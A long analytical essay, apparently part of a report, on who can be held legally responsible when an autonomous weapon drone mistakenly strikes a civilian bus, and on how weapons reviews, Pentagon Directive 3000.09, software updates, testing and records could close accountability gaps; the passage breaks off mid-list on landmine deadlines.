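Lawyers disagree about whether an operator who fails to stop an unlawful attack can count as having committed it. Most national criminal laws treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I also requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. Negotiators dropped a general rule on omissions from the Rome Statute, and scholars still disagree about what that implies. An operator who fails to check a target may breach the duty to take precautions, but Bo notes that neither treaty makes such a breach a crime in itself.

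Even where the law punishes omissions, the person must have been able to act. An operator with eight seconds and 29 other drones to watch can plausibly claim that they weren't able to. But they would have little defence if they recognised the bus and let the attack continue.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon in an attack, including a commander, performs the physical act of attacking, even if software selects the target and even if that software fails. If a faulty fuse sends a shell into a school, the gunner has still made the attack. Gaeta rejects the theory that a machine's movements could count as its own criminal acts. Modern criminal law depends on human action and will, though courts in the late Middle Ages tried animals.

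Gaeta's argument leaves open whether the commander is guilty, which depends largely on what the commander knew. Bo and colleagues report that some experts would require the commander to understand technically how the weapon reaches its results, while others would require only knowledge of its likely effects in a particular attack. Commanders can generally assume that others have already tested the weapon properly. This protects the commander in the bus case, who followed the manual. If a commander ignored the manual's limits, that could be evidence of intent or knowledge.

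Gaeta suggests that a user who launches the weapon again after it has hit unintended targets might have the necessary intent. One earlier mistake would not make another certain, but the user could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

Another possible route is command responsibility, under which commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility by dividing decisions among the machine, its developers and its operators. Command responsibility may also not apply if the operator has committed no crime, because a drone cannot commit one.

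### The approving official and the tester

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta raises the possibility that this duty also binds the individuals involved, so that a serious failure could make them criminally responsible, but she says the idea still needs testing. It could apply to the official who approved the drone, even though that official did not attack anyone. The case would be stronger against an official who approved a weapon without any legal examination than against one who relied on an incomplete summary.

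The tester is very unlikely to be convicted, because they noticed the problem and wrote it down. Whoever removed the note from the summary is more open to blame. But under the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of helping with a crime only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier to commit. Someone who hid a test result to win a contract did it for the money, and probably hoped that no bus would ever be hit.

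The same requirement protects most programmers from a charge of aiding a war crime. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, McFarland also considers whether developers could commit a crime through another person or as part of a common criminal purpose. The legal scholar Elliot Winter argues that joint criminal enterprise could reach software developers in certain contexts. Under the broadest version of that doctrine, a participant in a criminal plan is also responsible for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. It could apply to a team that builds drones for an army it knows to be massacring civilians. It is hard to apply to a company that sells an anti-tank weapon to an army that mostly obeys the law, because there is no criminal plan.

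### What the programmer did and what it caused

Autonomous weapons make it more important to know whether programmers can commit war crimes themselves. The legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, quoted on the website Rethinking SLIC, observe that a highly autonomous weapon may partly or fully replace combat personnel in their traditional roles. The people who write its software may take over part of those roles.

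The treaties forbid directing, making or launching unlawful attacks, and a programmer seems to do none of these. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Marta Bo therefore asks whether the programmer controlled the weapon's behaviour or its effects closely enough for a court to treat them as the result of the programmer's conduct. She cites McFarland and McCormack's view that programmers may control specific behaviour and effects as well as the general range of what a weapon can do.

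A rule to attack any object that transmits a certain signal supports that view, because the programmer has specified the behaviour exactly. The threshold in the bus case gives less control to the programmer, who did not know that mud would make a bus look like a tank.

To establish causation, courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the old threshold would have ruled out the bus, the programmer's change was a cause of the deaths. But so was the bus company's failure to wash the bus. Bo describes several theories that narrow the test:

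- American law often asks whether the result was foreseeable, or whether it fell within the risk that the person knew about or should have known about.
- Some German theories ask whether conduct of that kind generally produces such results, or whether it created the danger that the law was meant to prevent.
- Another theory asks whether an event that came between the conduct and the harm was chance or the defendant's own doing.

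On most of these theories the programmer is still connected to the deaths, because lowering a threshold predictably produces more false alarms. The connection would be weaker if enemy soldiers had disguised the bus as a tank, and might be weaker if annotators had labelled muddy buses as tanks without the programmer's knowledge. International criminal law has not settled on a theory, so a programmer cannot be sure which one a court would use.

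The prosecutor also has to find out what happened inside the software. Bo and colleagues think digital logs might help, although a trained model's inner workings can remain hard to understand.

In two civilian cases, prosecutors focused on the last person who could have intervened. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both Uber and its safety driver, but prosecutors charged only the driver and ended their investigation of Uber. A California court later convicted a Tesla driver whose car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people in 2019. Both drivers were supposed to be watching the road, but no one is assigned to watch a swarm that has no radio link.

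### Code written in peacetime

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta concludes that programmers cannot in principle commit war crimes when a weapon fails, because they usually work in peacetime and not for any particular war. She adds that the same is true of people who develop other weapons.

Bo answers that programmers may write or update software during a war, which makes the connection much easier to show. She also argues that a programmer's control may continue after the programming ends, until its effects appear in a conflict.

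Her second answer works best for someone who prepares software for an invasion next month. It is harder to apply to the programmer in the bus case, who finished work three years before the war began. The ICC's list of the elements of each war crime requires the defendant to have been aware of the facts that established an armed conflict, and a programmer cannot have been aware of a war that had not started. A court that relied only on the code's later effects would also have to explain why the designer of an ordinary fuse was in a different position.

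In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law leaves too much to "silent decisions made in the server farms of defense contractors". He calls for rules on just preparation for war. Such rules could place duties on developers before any fighting begins, but they would not retroactively make a peacetime mistake a war crime.

### Negligence and recklessness

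The programmer's state of mind may be the hardest element to prove. The table shows how the two treaties would apply depending on what the programmer knew, if a prosecutor could prove every other element.

| What the programmer knew or wanted | Legal term | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drones to hit buses | Direct intent | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain that they would | Indirect intent | Guilty | Guilty |
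| Saw a serious risk and took it anyway | Recklessness | Probably guilty | Disputed, but probably not guilty |
| Missed a risk that a careful programmer would have seen | Negligence | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Could not have seen the risk | Accident | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Additional Protocol I requires a person to have acted "wilfully". According to the Red Cross commentary, this includes accepting that a result might happen, but not ordinary negligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also treated recklessness as wilful.

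The Rome Statute's general rule requires "intent and knowledge". Under this rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Some still argue for including *dolus eventualis*, a related idea from continental European law in which people foresee a harmful result and reconcile themselves to it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC's judgment in the Katanga case confirms that neither recklessness nor *dolus eventualis* is enough. The debate continues because the definition of the crime of attacking civilians uses the word "intentionally", which may not match the general rule exactly.

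Error rates make it harder to separate a risk from a certainty. In the earlier threshold example, there were 980 civilian vehicles on the road and the stricter threshold wrongly flagged 0.2% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is

1 − 0.998^980 ≈ 86%

After ten missions like this, the chance that the weapon has hit a civilian vehicle is almost 100%. Someone who knows these figures can be practically sure that it will hit civilian vehicles, but can't know which ones. A prosecutor could argue that the strikes therefore occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that a war crime concerns a particular attack, and that a programmer who knows the error rate may know nothing about the road where that attack happened. The prosecutor's argument becomes stronger as an army buys more copies of the software, because each copy has the same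 flaw.

A good reason not to punish negligence as a war crime is that criminal law is supposed to identify people who have done something morally wrong, and a programmer who overlooks mud is very different from someone who tries to kill bus passengers. But this rule can leave a programmer who tests muddy vehicles and records the risk more exposed to prosecution than one who never tests them, because the record is evidence of recklessness, while the programmer who didn't test may be only negligent. A prosecutor could argue that deliberately avoiding the test shows awareness of the risk, but that is difficult to prove.

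National law can go further. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat negligence as a disciplinary offence. Ordinary laws on causing death might also apply. Soldiers are immune from these laws when their acts comply with the law of armed conflict, but a civilian programmer is not a combatant and could not rely on that immunity.

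### Foreseeable risks within one's own job

Bo proposes that programmers should be responsible for foreseeable risks that their own job required them to prevent. An engineer who sets a threshold would answer for predictable false alarms, but not for an interface that gave the operator too little time.

The proposal builds on a condition that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand its possible effects, or be in a position to understand them. Bo restates this condition in terms of whether risks are foreseeable, so that meaningful human control would help courts trace a crime to someone who could have foreseen it.

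This is fairer than blaming everyone who worked on the code, and it covers people whose early decisions a court might ignore if it looked only at the launch. But Bo's proposal helps more with causation than with guilt, because someone can be in a position to understand a risk without foreseeing it. The programmer in the bus case could have asked for the test results and did not. That may satisfy the tracing condition, but if the programmer never thought about muddy vehicles, it looks like negligence, which is not enough for a war crime under either treaty.

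The case becomes harder if many people wrote the software. Suppose one engineer trained the model, another set the threshold and a third wrote a rule that skipped the second check for objects with high scores. Each choice was reasonable alone, but together they caused the weapon to hit the bus. None of the engineers had the job of checking how the parts worked together. A company could divide the work this way to protect its staff from blame.

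The company could appoint one engineer to understand the complete system. That would help satisfy the tracing condition and give the others someone to warn. But without the authority to delay the weapon, the engineer would mainly be a scapegoat. Even a capable engineer might be unable to predict how a large trained model behaves with unfamiliar objects. The tracing condition would then be a reason not to use the weapon, but it would not establish who is guilty if an army used it anyway.

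An update during the war can strengthen the case against a programmer. Suppose the army reports that the drones have hit two buses, and the programmer lowers the threshold further because too many tanks are still escaping. The programmer now knows about the war, the place and the mistake, so the connection to the conflict is clear and there is good evidence of recklessness. Bo notes that programmers may change target parameters during an operation, so a court could ask what they foresaw about a specific attack.

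But an update can also make responsibility harder to trace. If a second programmer changes only the navigation software, the drone that hits the bus is still using the recogniser written four years earlier, which the second programmer may never have examined. If the original programmer receives the reports about the buses and does nothing, that failure happens during the war, but a prosecutor has to show that the programmer had a legal duty to correct the software. A contract to maintain the drones might help establish that duty. Without it, a programmer who tries to fix the weapon could face more legal risk than one who does nothing.

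### Making the state answer

The bus passengers' families may not need to find a guilty programmer if they can hold the state responsible. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands". The commander belonged to the armed forces, so under this rule the strike was an act of the state.

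The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin has questioned whether this works for a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. She argues the link between the human decision and the unlawful result becomes too weak. She would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

Gaeta thinks this solves a problem that does not exist. Boutin accepts that a state is responsible when an operator has a limited chance to override the weapon, because officials decided to use it and set its parameters. Officials make the same decisions about a weapon without an override. Gaeta also points out that the United Nations' rules on state responsibility attribute a person's conduct to a state because the person was carrying out one of its functions, and do not require that conduct to have caused the breach. Her reply is convincing, and it means that a strike can be the state's act even when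 many people wrote the software.

The families would still have to show that the state broke a rule. Some lawyers believe the rules on attacks allow honest and reasonable mistakes. If they are right, the state may not have broken the law by hitting a bus that its forces reasonably took for a tank. Gaeta believes the state would still have violated the rule, because its forces attacked civilians. This disagreement matters more to the families than the one about attribution, because a state that can excuse any reasonable mistake has little reason to worry about mistakes that its software makes unforeseeable.

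### War torts

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, imagines autonomous weapons sinking a cruise ship, destroying a village or shooting down a passenger jet without anybody acting intentionally or recklessly. She argues that nobody can or should be held criminally liable in such a case, but that the victims should still have a remedy.

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if no one has committed a crime. Crootof proposes a similar category for war that would make states accountable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons. The families would then not need to prove what the programmer was thinking. The state that benefited militarily from the drones would pay for their mistakes, which would give it a reason to buy safer ones.

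Governments would first have to accept this liability, and they would probably resist. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of using the weapons. War torts are therefore a poor substitute for prosecuting reckless people, but they would help in the many cases where nobody was reckless.

States sometimes pay without such a system. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. But those families had a government willing to pursue the case for years.

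### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

Families could also try to sue the company that wrote the software. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, finds significant obstacles to personal accountability under both criminal and civil law. Two American cases show how large these obstacles can be for claims against manufacturers.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that his son could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government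 did not.

This defence would protect a company that set a threshold the Pentagon had approved in detail. It is less certain to protect one whose contract required only a drone that could find tanks and left the threshold to its engineers. The company would also risk losing the defence if it had removed the note about muddy vehicles before sending the test summary to the government.

*Koohi v. United States* (1992) creates a further obstacle. Families of people on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies that built the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims. American law bars suits against the government over its forces' wartime combat activities, and the court held that this also ruled out the claims against the companies. It reasoned that forces in authorised combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack, even those they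 attack by mistake. The bus passengers' families might therefore lose even if they could prove that the company had hidden the defect.

*Koohi* is not a Supreme Court ruling, and its scope is open to argument. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Hencely v. Fluor*, a case about whether a contractor that allegedly broke military instructions can rely on similar protection. A company that followed its instructions has a stronger claim to protection, because juries would otherwise be judging the government's choices about weapons. That reason is much weaker if the company hid information the government needed to make those choices.

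### Is this gap special to autonomous weapons?

Most of the difficulties in the bus case are older than autonomous weapons. Lawyers already disagreed about recklessness, omissions and indiscriminate attacks, and designers of ordinary bombs also work in peacetime. A human decision close to the strike also does not guarantee that anyone will be punished. The Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, although the people who ordered and carried it out had watched the car for hours.

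Defenders of existing law can also point out that it already covers the clearest wrongs. A programmer who deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians can be guilty of a war crime, and so can a commander who launches a weapon knowing it will attack them. Some deaths in war are accidents, so the lack of a conviction is not necessarily a gap in the law if nobody was at fault.

In her reply to Heller, Bo agrees that an accountability gap already exists but says that nobody should accept it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can neatly compare the gaps in human and autonomous warfare. Even so, there is reason to expect autonomous weapons to widen existing gaps. A court can ask a soldier who fires at a bus what he saw. In the drone case, the tester knew about the mud, the programmer knew the threshold and the commander knew the road. Nobody knew all three, and the law does not combine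 what they knew to make one person guilty.

Armed forces could reduce this problem without a new treaty by giving test results to the people who launch the weapon. If the manual had included the tester's note, the commander would have had to decide whether to send the drones down a muddy road. A court could then have asked why the commander took that risk.

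## Who checks the software before use and after each change?

The tester in the bus case found the fault three years before the strike, but the official who approved the drones never saw the tester's note. International law requires states to check new weapons, and the Pentagon has added its own checks for autonomous ones. Both kinds of check work best when a weapon stays the same after approval, but software usually changes.

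### Weapons reviews under Article 36

When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether the weapon would be unlawful. The duty therefore covers decisions that people make years before a strike. A government that imports a drone must also review it, even if the manufacturer won't show the government's lawyers the training data.

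The treaty lets each state choose who reviews a weapon. Usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces do it, with advice from engineers, doctors and weapons specialists. They check whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as is the case for lasers designed to blind people, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also check whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use, so a rifle passes even though someone could shoot a civilian with it.

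A recogniser may be less accurate in one country than in another, whereas a rifle's accuracy stays about the same. In the earlier example, 89% of strikes at threshold B hit tanks, but only 62% did in a place with fewer tanks. A lawyer who simply approves "the drone" has considered neither case. A more useful approval would name the setting and the conditions, such as "threshold B, with at least ten tanks per 1,000 vehicles", which would keep the share of strikes that hit tanks at about 80% or higher. The commander would then need an estimate of how common tanks are before each launch.

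More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but researchers know of only about 20 states with a regular review procedure. One of them is the United States, which is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Article 36 does not require governments to publish their reviews, and they rarely do, so outsiders can't tell whether other governments review their weapons secretly or not at all.

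Article 36 mentions only new weapons. A 2006 Red Cross guide says that states should also review existing weapons after any modification that alters their function. This advice is easy to apply to a missile with a new warhead. A retrained tank recogniser still has the function of finding tanks, but it may mistake different things for them. Reviewers who look only for a new function would miss this change in its errors, which is the change that matters most to civilians.

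### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Firlej and Taeihagh observed that the 2012 version of the directive focused mainly on the design stage. American policy therefore accepts judgement exercised before the weapon acts, which makes the checks on that judgement more important.

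Three senior officials must approve a weapon before development, and a panel with one different member must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The second panel must check that tests were realistic and allowed for enemy countermeasures. It must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is especially relevant to swarms.

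Many weapons do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.
- So are weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they aim only at equipment and an operator supervises them.
- Weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment are exempt too.

The Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the second exemption, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

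The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules, but it has no stated time limit.

### When does changed software need a new approval?

The directive requires "appropriate" checks on any software change made after the first operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. The armed services must also arrange legal reviews of modifications. A new senior review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside that approval. The table applies this rule to some likely changes.

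| Change | Why it matters | New senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix a navigation fault | The weapon may search a slightly different area | Probably not |
| Engineers retrain the recogniser on new images | It may confuse different civilian vehicles with tanks | Only if the new model differs substantially |
| A programmer lowers the threshold | The weapon hits more civilian vehicles | Unclear, since a setting may not count as an algorithm |
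| Engineers add a type of target | New groups of people are at risk | Yes, if the approval did not cover that type |
| The army moves the weapon from desert to towns | The old error rates may no longer hold | Yes, if the approval did not cover towns |

In the last row, nobody has changed the software at all. The directive is right to include this case, as the Patriot's failures show.

The directive doesn't define "substantially", so much depends on how broadly the officials wrote the first approval. If they approved attacks on "military vehicles in all terrain", hardly any update would fall outside it. Each of ten rounds of retraining may also seem minor, even if the tenth model behaves very differently from the first. The tenth model could still need a new review, because the directive compares a changed weapon with the one that officials approved, not the previous version. But to find out,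 somebody has to keep the approved version and run both on the same test images.

An armed service or defence agency can ask a working group of officials for advice on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but a service that wants to avoid delay has a reason not to ask.

Britain, unlike the United States, is bound by Article 36. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review each weapon at several stages of its procurement. This suits software better than a single review at the end, although updates continue for years after the last stage. The British lawyers assess whether a weapon is lawful, whereas American officials can also reject a lawful weapon that they consider unreliable. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as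 flexible as the American wording.

### Is the directive still in force?

The current public text replaced the 2012 version in January 2023, and the department did not replace it in 2025. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner in the week of the deadline, did not mention a new text. There seem to have been no public reports of a new version by mid-November. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publicity, so it is uncertain whether the 2023 rules still apply in full.

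A week after the order, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The order also requires the department to review the directive every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). These reviews would keep the rules current, but they would not make anyone re-examine a weapon that officials approved five years ago.

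Congress may put some of the rules into law. A Senate committee has approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and termination, and to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls that a "big change". The directive would then cover software that draws up target lists for people to approve, which can now shape hundreds of strikes without counting as a weapon. CSIS has proposed much the same.

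### Who has time to test?

The directive gives DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the job of setting standards for realistic tests and directing how the services retest a weapon after a change. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. His memorandum called some of the office's functions redundant.

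The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut did not close their test ranges. It reduced the number of people outside the services who can object that a test was too easy. That loss is serious for autonomous weapons because image-recognition software can score highly on a test when the vehicles, weather and terrain resemble those in its training images.

The Pentagon also has few specialists in responsible AI. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by GAO auditors. In 2023, the division that helps teach staff the department's guidelines had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in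 operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

Monitoring is how an army would discover that a model has gone out of date, so it is worrying that officials in charge of building such systems did not know whether it would happen. Ten projects are a small sample, though, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. The guidelines are also only a memorandum, as the director of the review pointed out.

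Some plans would bring testers closer to the people who want the weapons. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, describes a Senate proposal to make the commander of a new robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. That commander would probably understand the machines better than an outside office does, and could arrange trials quickly. But the same officer might have promised the weapons to troops by a certain date, which would make it harder to fail them in a test.

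### Records that someone else can check

After a wrongful strike, investigators need to know which model, threshold, target list and map were on the drone. That is hard to work out if the drone blew itself up and half the swarm had missed the latest update. The crew's ground equipment could save a copy of these details when it loads the software. This would cost little, and the copy would survive the explosion.

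A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. But because the record covers the tools used to write or test the code, it would not necessarily show which images were used to train a model to recognise tanks, or which version of that model was used in flight on a given day.

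A version number also does not show why someone made a choice. An engineer choosing between the two thresholds in the earlier example could write: "We chose B. Per 1,000 vehicles, it misses three more tanks than A and wrongly strikes about 18 fewer vehicles." A lawyer, tester or commander could understand that explanation and object to it. The record should also name the person who accepted the tradeoff.

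A record of why someone chose a threshold could help a prosecutor prove recklessness, so a voluntary system would put the most careful people at greater legal risk. If the rules required a recorded reason for every threshold, a missing record would be a breach, and leaving the reason out would no longer be safer.

Under the Pentagon's 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, officials must document any denial of a request and send the rationale to a joint task force, according to the department's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The announcement does not mention a similar record for approvals. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the unit that made the request notifies Hegseth's office. Drones are a real danger to bases, so slow decisions can get people killed.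 But an official who has to justify only refusals has an incentive to approve. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November. If this was the same memorandum, some details may have changed.

### Tests where the weapon will be used

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone and satellite images, shows why it matters where software is tested. *Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that Maven's training data initially came from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the Americans tried to use Maven to follow refugee movements, it did not work well enough to be useful. Nobody died as a result, because they were only using Maven for observation,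 but they had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

ARI wants every military AI system to have a "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the model, the failures they found, and the uses for which the system is not certified. In the bus case, the tester's note about muddy vehicles would have belonged on the card. The card helps only if someone updates it whenever the model changes. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, notes that Congress has already told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the models it uses. That framework could supply the card's headings.

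A trial in the right place still differs from a trial in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, Hegseth's initiative to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons. An October 2026 letter about the project says the department will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. In combat, troops would quickly find out whether a drone can survive jamming, which no test range reproduces perfectly. But errors discovered in combat can harm people nearby. A drone that destroys many vehicles may also look successful if nobody checks afterward what the vehicles were.

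The September instruction moves test planning earlier and connects operational evaluation to the automated systems programmers use to release updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Automated tests could compare every new recogniser with the old one on thousands of stored images within hours. These tests work well for finding old mistakes that have returned, but they can't reveal a problem with a type of bus that appears in none of the images, so someone still has to collect pictures from the place where the army will fight.

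### Approvals that expire and software that someone can withdraw

An approval could end on a fixed date unless officials renew it. The counter-drone memorandum already permits time-bound approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. The aim is to get weapons into use sooner, but an end date could also make officials review old ones.

An expiry date alone would be a weak safeguard for software that changes quickly. With a new model every ten days, a one-year approval would cover about 36 models. Officials could instead make the approval expire after a certain number of retrainings, a move to another region, or a confirmed strike on a civilian object. They would also need to require new test results before renewing it, or renewal would become a formality.

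If the approval for a ship's air-defence system expired during an attack and the system switched off, sailors could die because a scheduled check had been missed. The system could instead drop back to a mode in which a person has to fire, which Aegis already has.

Faults can appear before the expiry date, so someone also needs the authority to withdraw a version at once. The directive requires designers to make it possible to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Whether anyone does so in time depends on who receives the fault reports and what that person may order. In 1991, an official with a duty to act on the reports about the Patriot's clock could have ordered regular restarts. For a recogniser, the official might order a return to the last approved version, which is possible only if the army has kept it.

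The commander using the weapon should not hold this power alone. A unit under attack may have good reasons to accept a faulty drone, but it sees only its own drones' mistakes. If five units each report one odd strike, they may be describing the same fault.

### Can the supplier set limits?

The company that makes a model may know its weaknesses before the army does. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's refusal was a decision about force made before anyone had planned a mission, and it ruled out a whole use of the software, as a target list can rule out a type of target.

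A private company's limit on how its model may be used can prevent an army from relying on the model in a role the company considers unsafe. But the company can change the limit, and the army can buy from a less demanding competitor. Citizens also have little influence over the company's choice, whereas they can at least vote out a government whose weapons policy they reject.

The White House's June memorandum shifts power away from suppliers by telling agencies to write contracts that prevent companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also lists material modification among the changes that need approval. The restriction is sensible in that troops could die if a company switched off their software during a battle. But a supplier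 that discovers a dangerous fault then has to persuade the government to act. Contracts could require the supplier to report faults and a named official to answer within a day or two.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Any waiver of that rule lasts at most a year, whereas a waiver of the senior review for an autonomous weapon could last indefinitely under the 2023 directive.

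### What would five seconds secure?

ARI also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it and they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI aims to make human approval the normal arrangement, so that anyone who wants to remove it must justify doing so.

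The figure comes partly from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene when an automated car hands over control. ARI concludes from this kind of research that people grasp very little in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. But a driver mostly has to notice where the other cars are, while someone who approves a strike may have to work out whether a man is carrying a rifle or a ladder. Five seconds may be too short for that, even if the picture is clear.

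ARI itself describes five seconds as a minimum that does not guarantee real oversight, and says an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it. By that standard, its five-second rule would leave operators without effective control. ARI also says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds before it shot down the British Tornado. If the crew had about a minute, as the British inquiry found, then even about twelve times ARI's minimum did not prevent the mistake. The Patriot might be exempt from the rule anyway, as a time-critical defence.

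In a swarm, a five-second delay before each strike does not guarantee the operator five seconds to consider each target. Suppose 30 drones each find a target at the same moment. All 30 countdowns end five seconds later, when the operator has had time to consider only one target. If the operator instead gets five seconds for each target in turn, the last decision comes after two and a half minutes. By then, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has gone about two kilometres. A useful law would have to count the operator's attention to each target separately and forbid the weapon to fire just because the operator has not objected.

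The rule could still do some good. An operator with clear video and only one drone might notice a child entering a building, which no one could have predicted in a record or approval. Engineers would also have to build in a pause, a usable picture and a way to reply, years before a strike. The delay would make almost no difference to attacks on parked vehicles.

Nobody could discover in five seconds that a programmer had lowered the threshold or that a summary had left out a test result. The operator in the bus case had eight seconds.

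## What limits have states proposed?

A rule like ARI's five seconds would put a person's decision just before each strike. Governments meeting in Geneva have mostly discussed how long, how far and against what a weapon may act after the last person has decided. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering.

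Many states favour what SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls a "two-tiered" approach, banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, had already proposed banning weapons that target people, weapons that can change the conditions under which they use force, and weapons for which nobody can effectively understand those conditions. It proposed that users control when, where and for how long all other autonomous weapons operate.

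A ban on unpredictable weapons restricts what people may leave to software, while a limit on how long or over what area a weapon may operate keeps the last human decision fairly close in time to the strike.

### The deadlines for landmines

The CCW already has a time limit for one weapon that acts long after people release it. Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over ground that none of their own soldiers will visit. Amended Protocol II, which states agreed in 1996, sets two deadlines for anti-personnel mines of this kind:

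- At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days.
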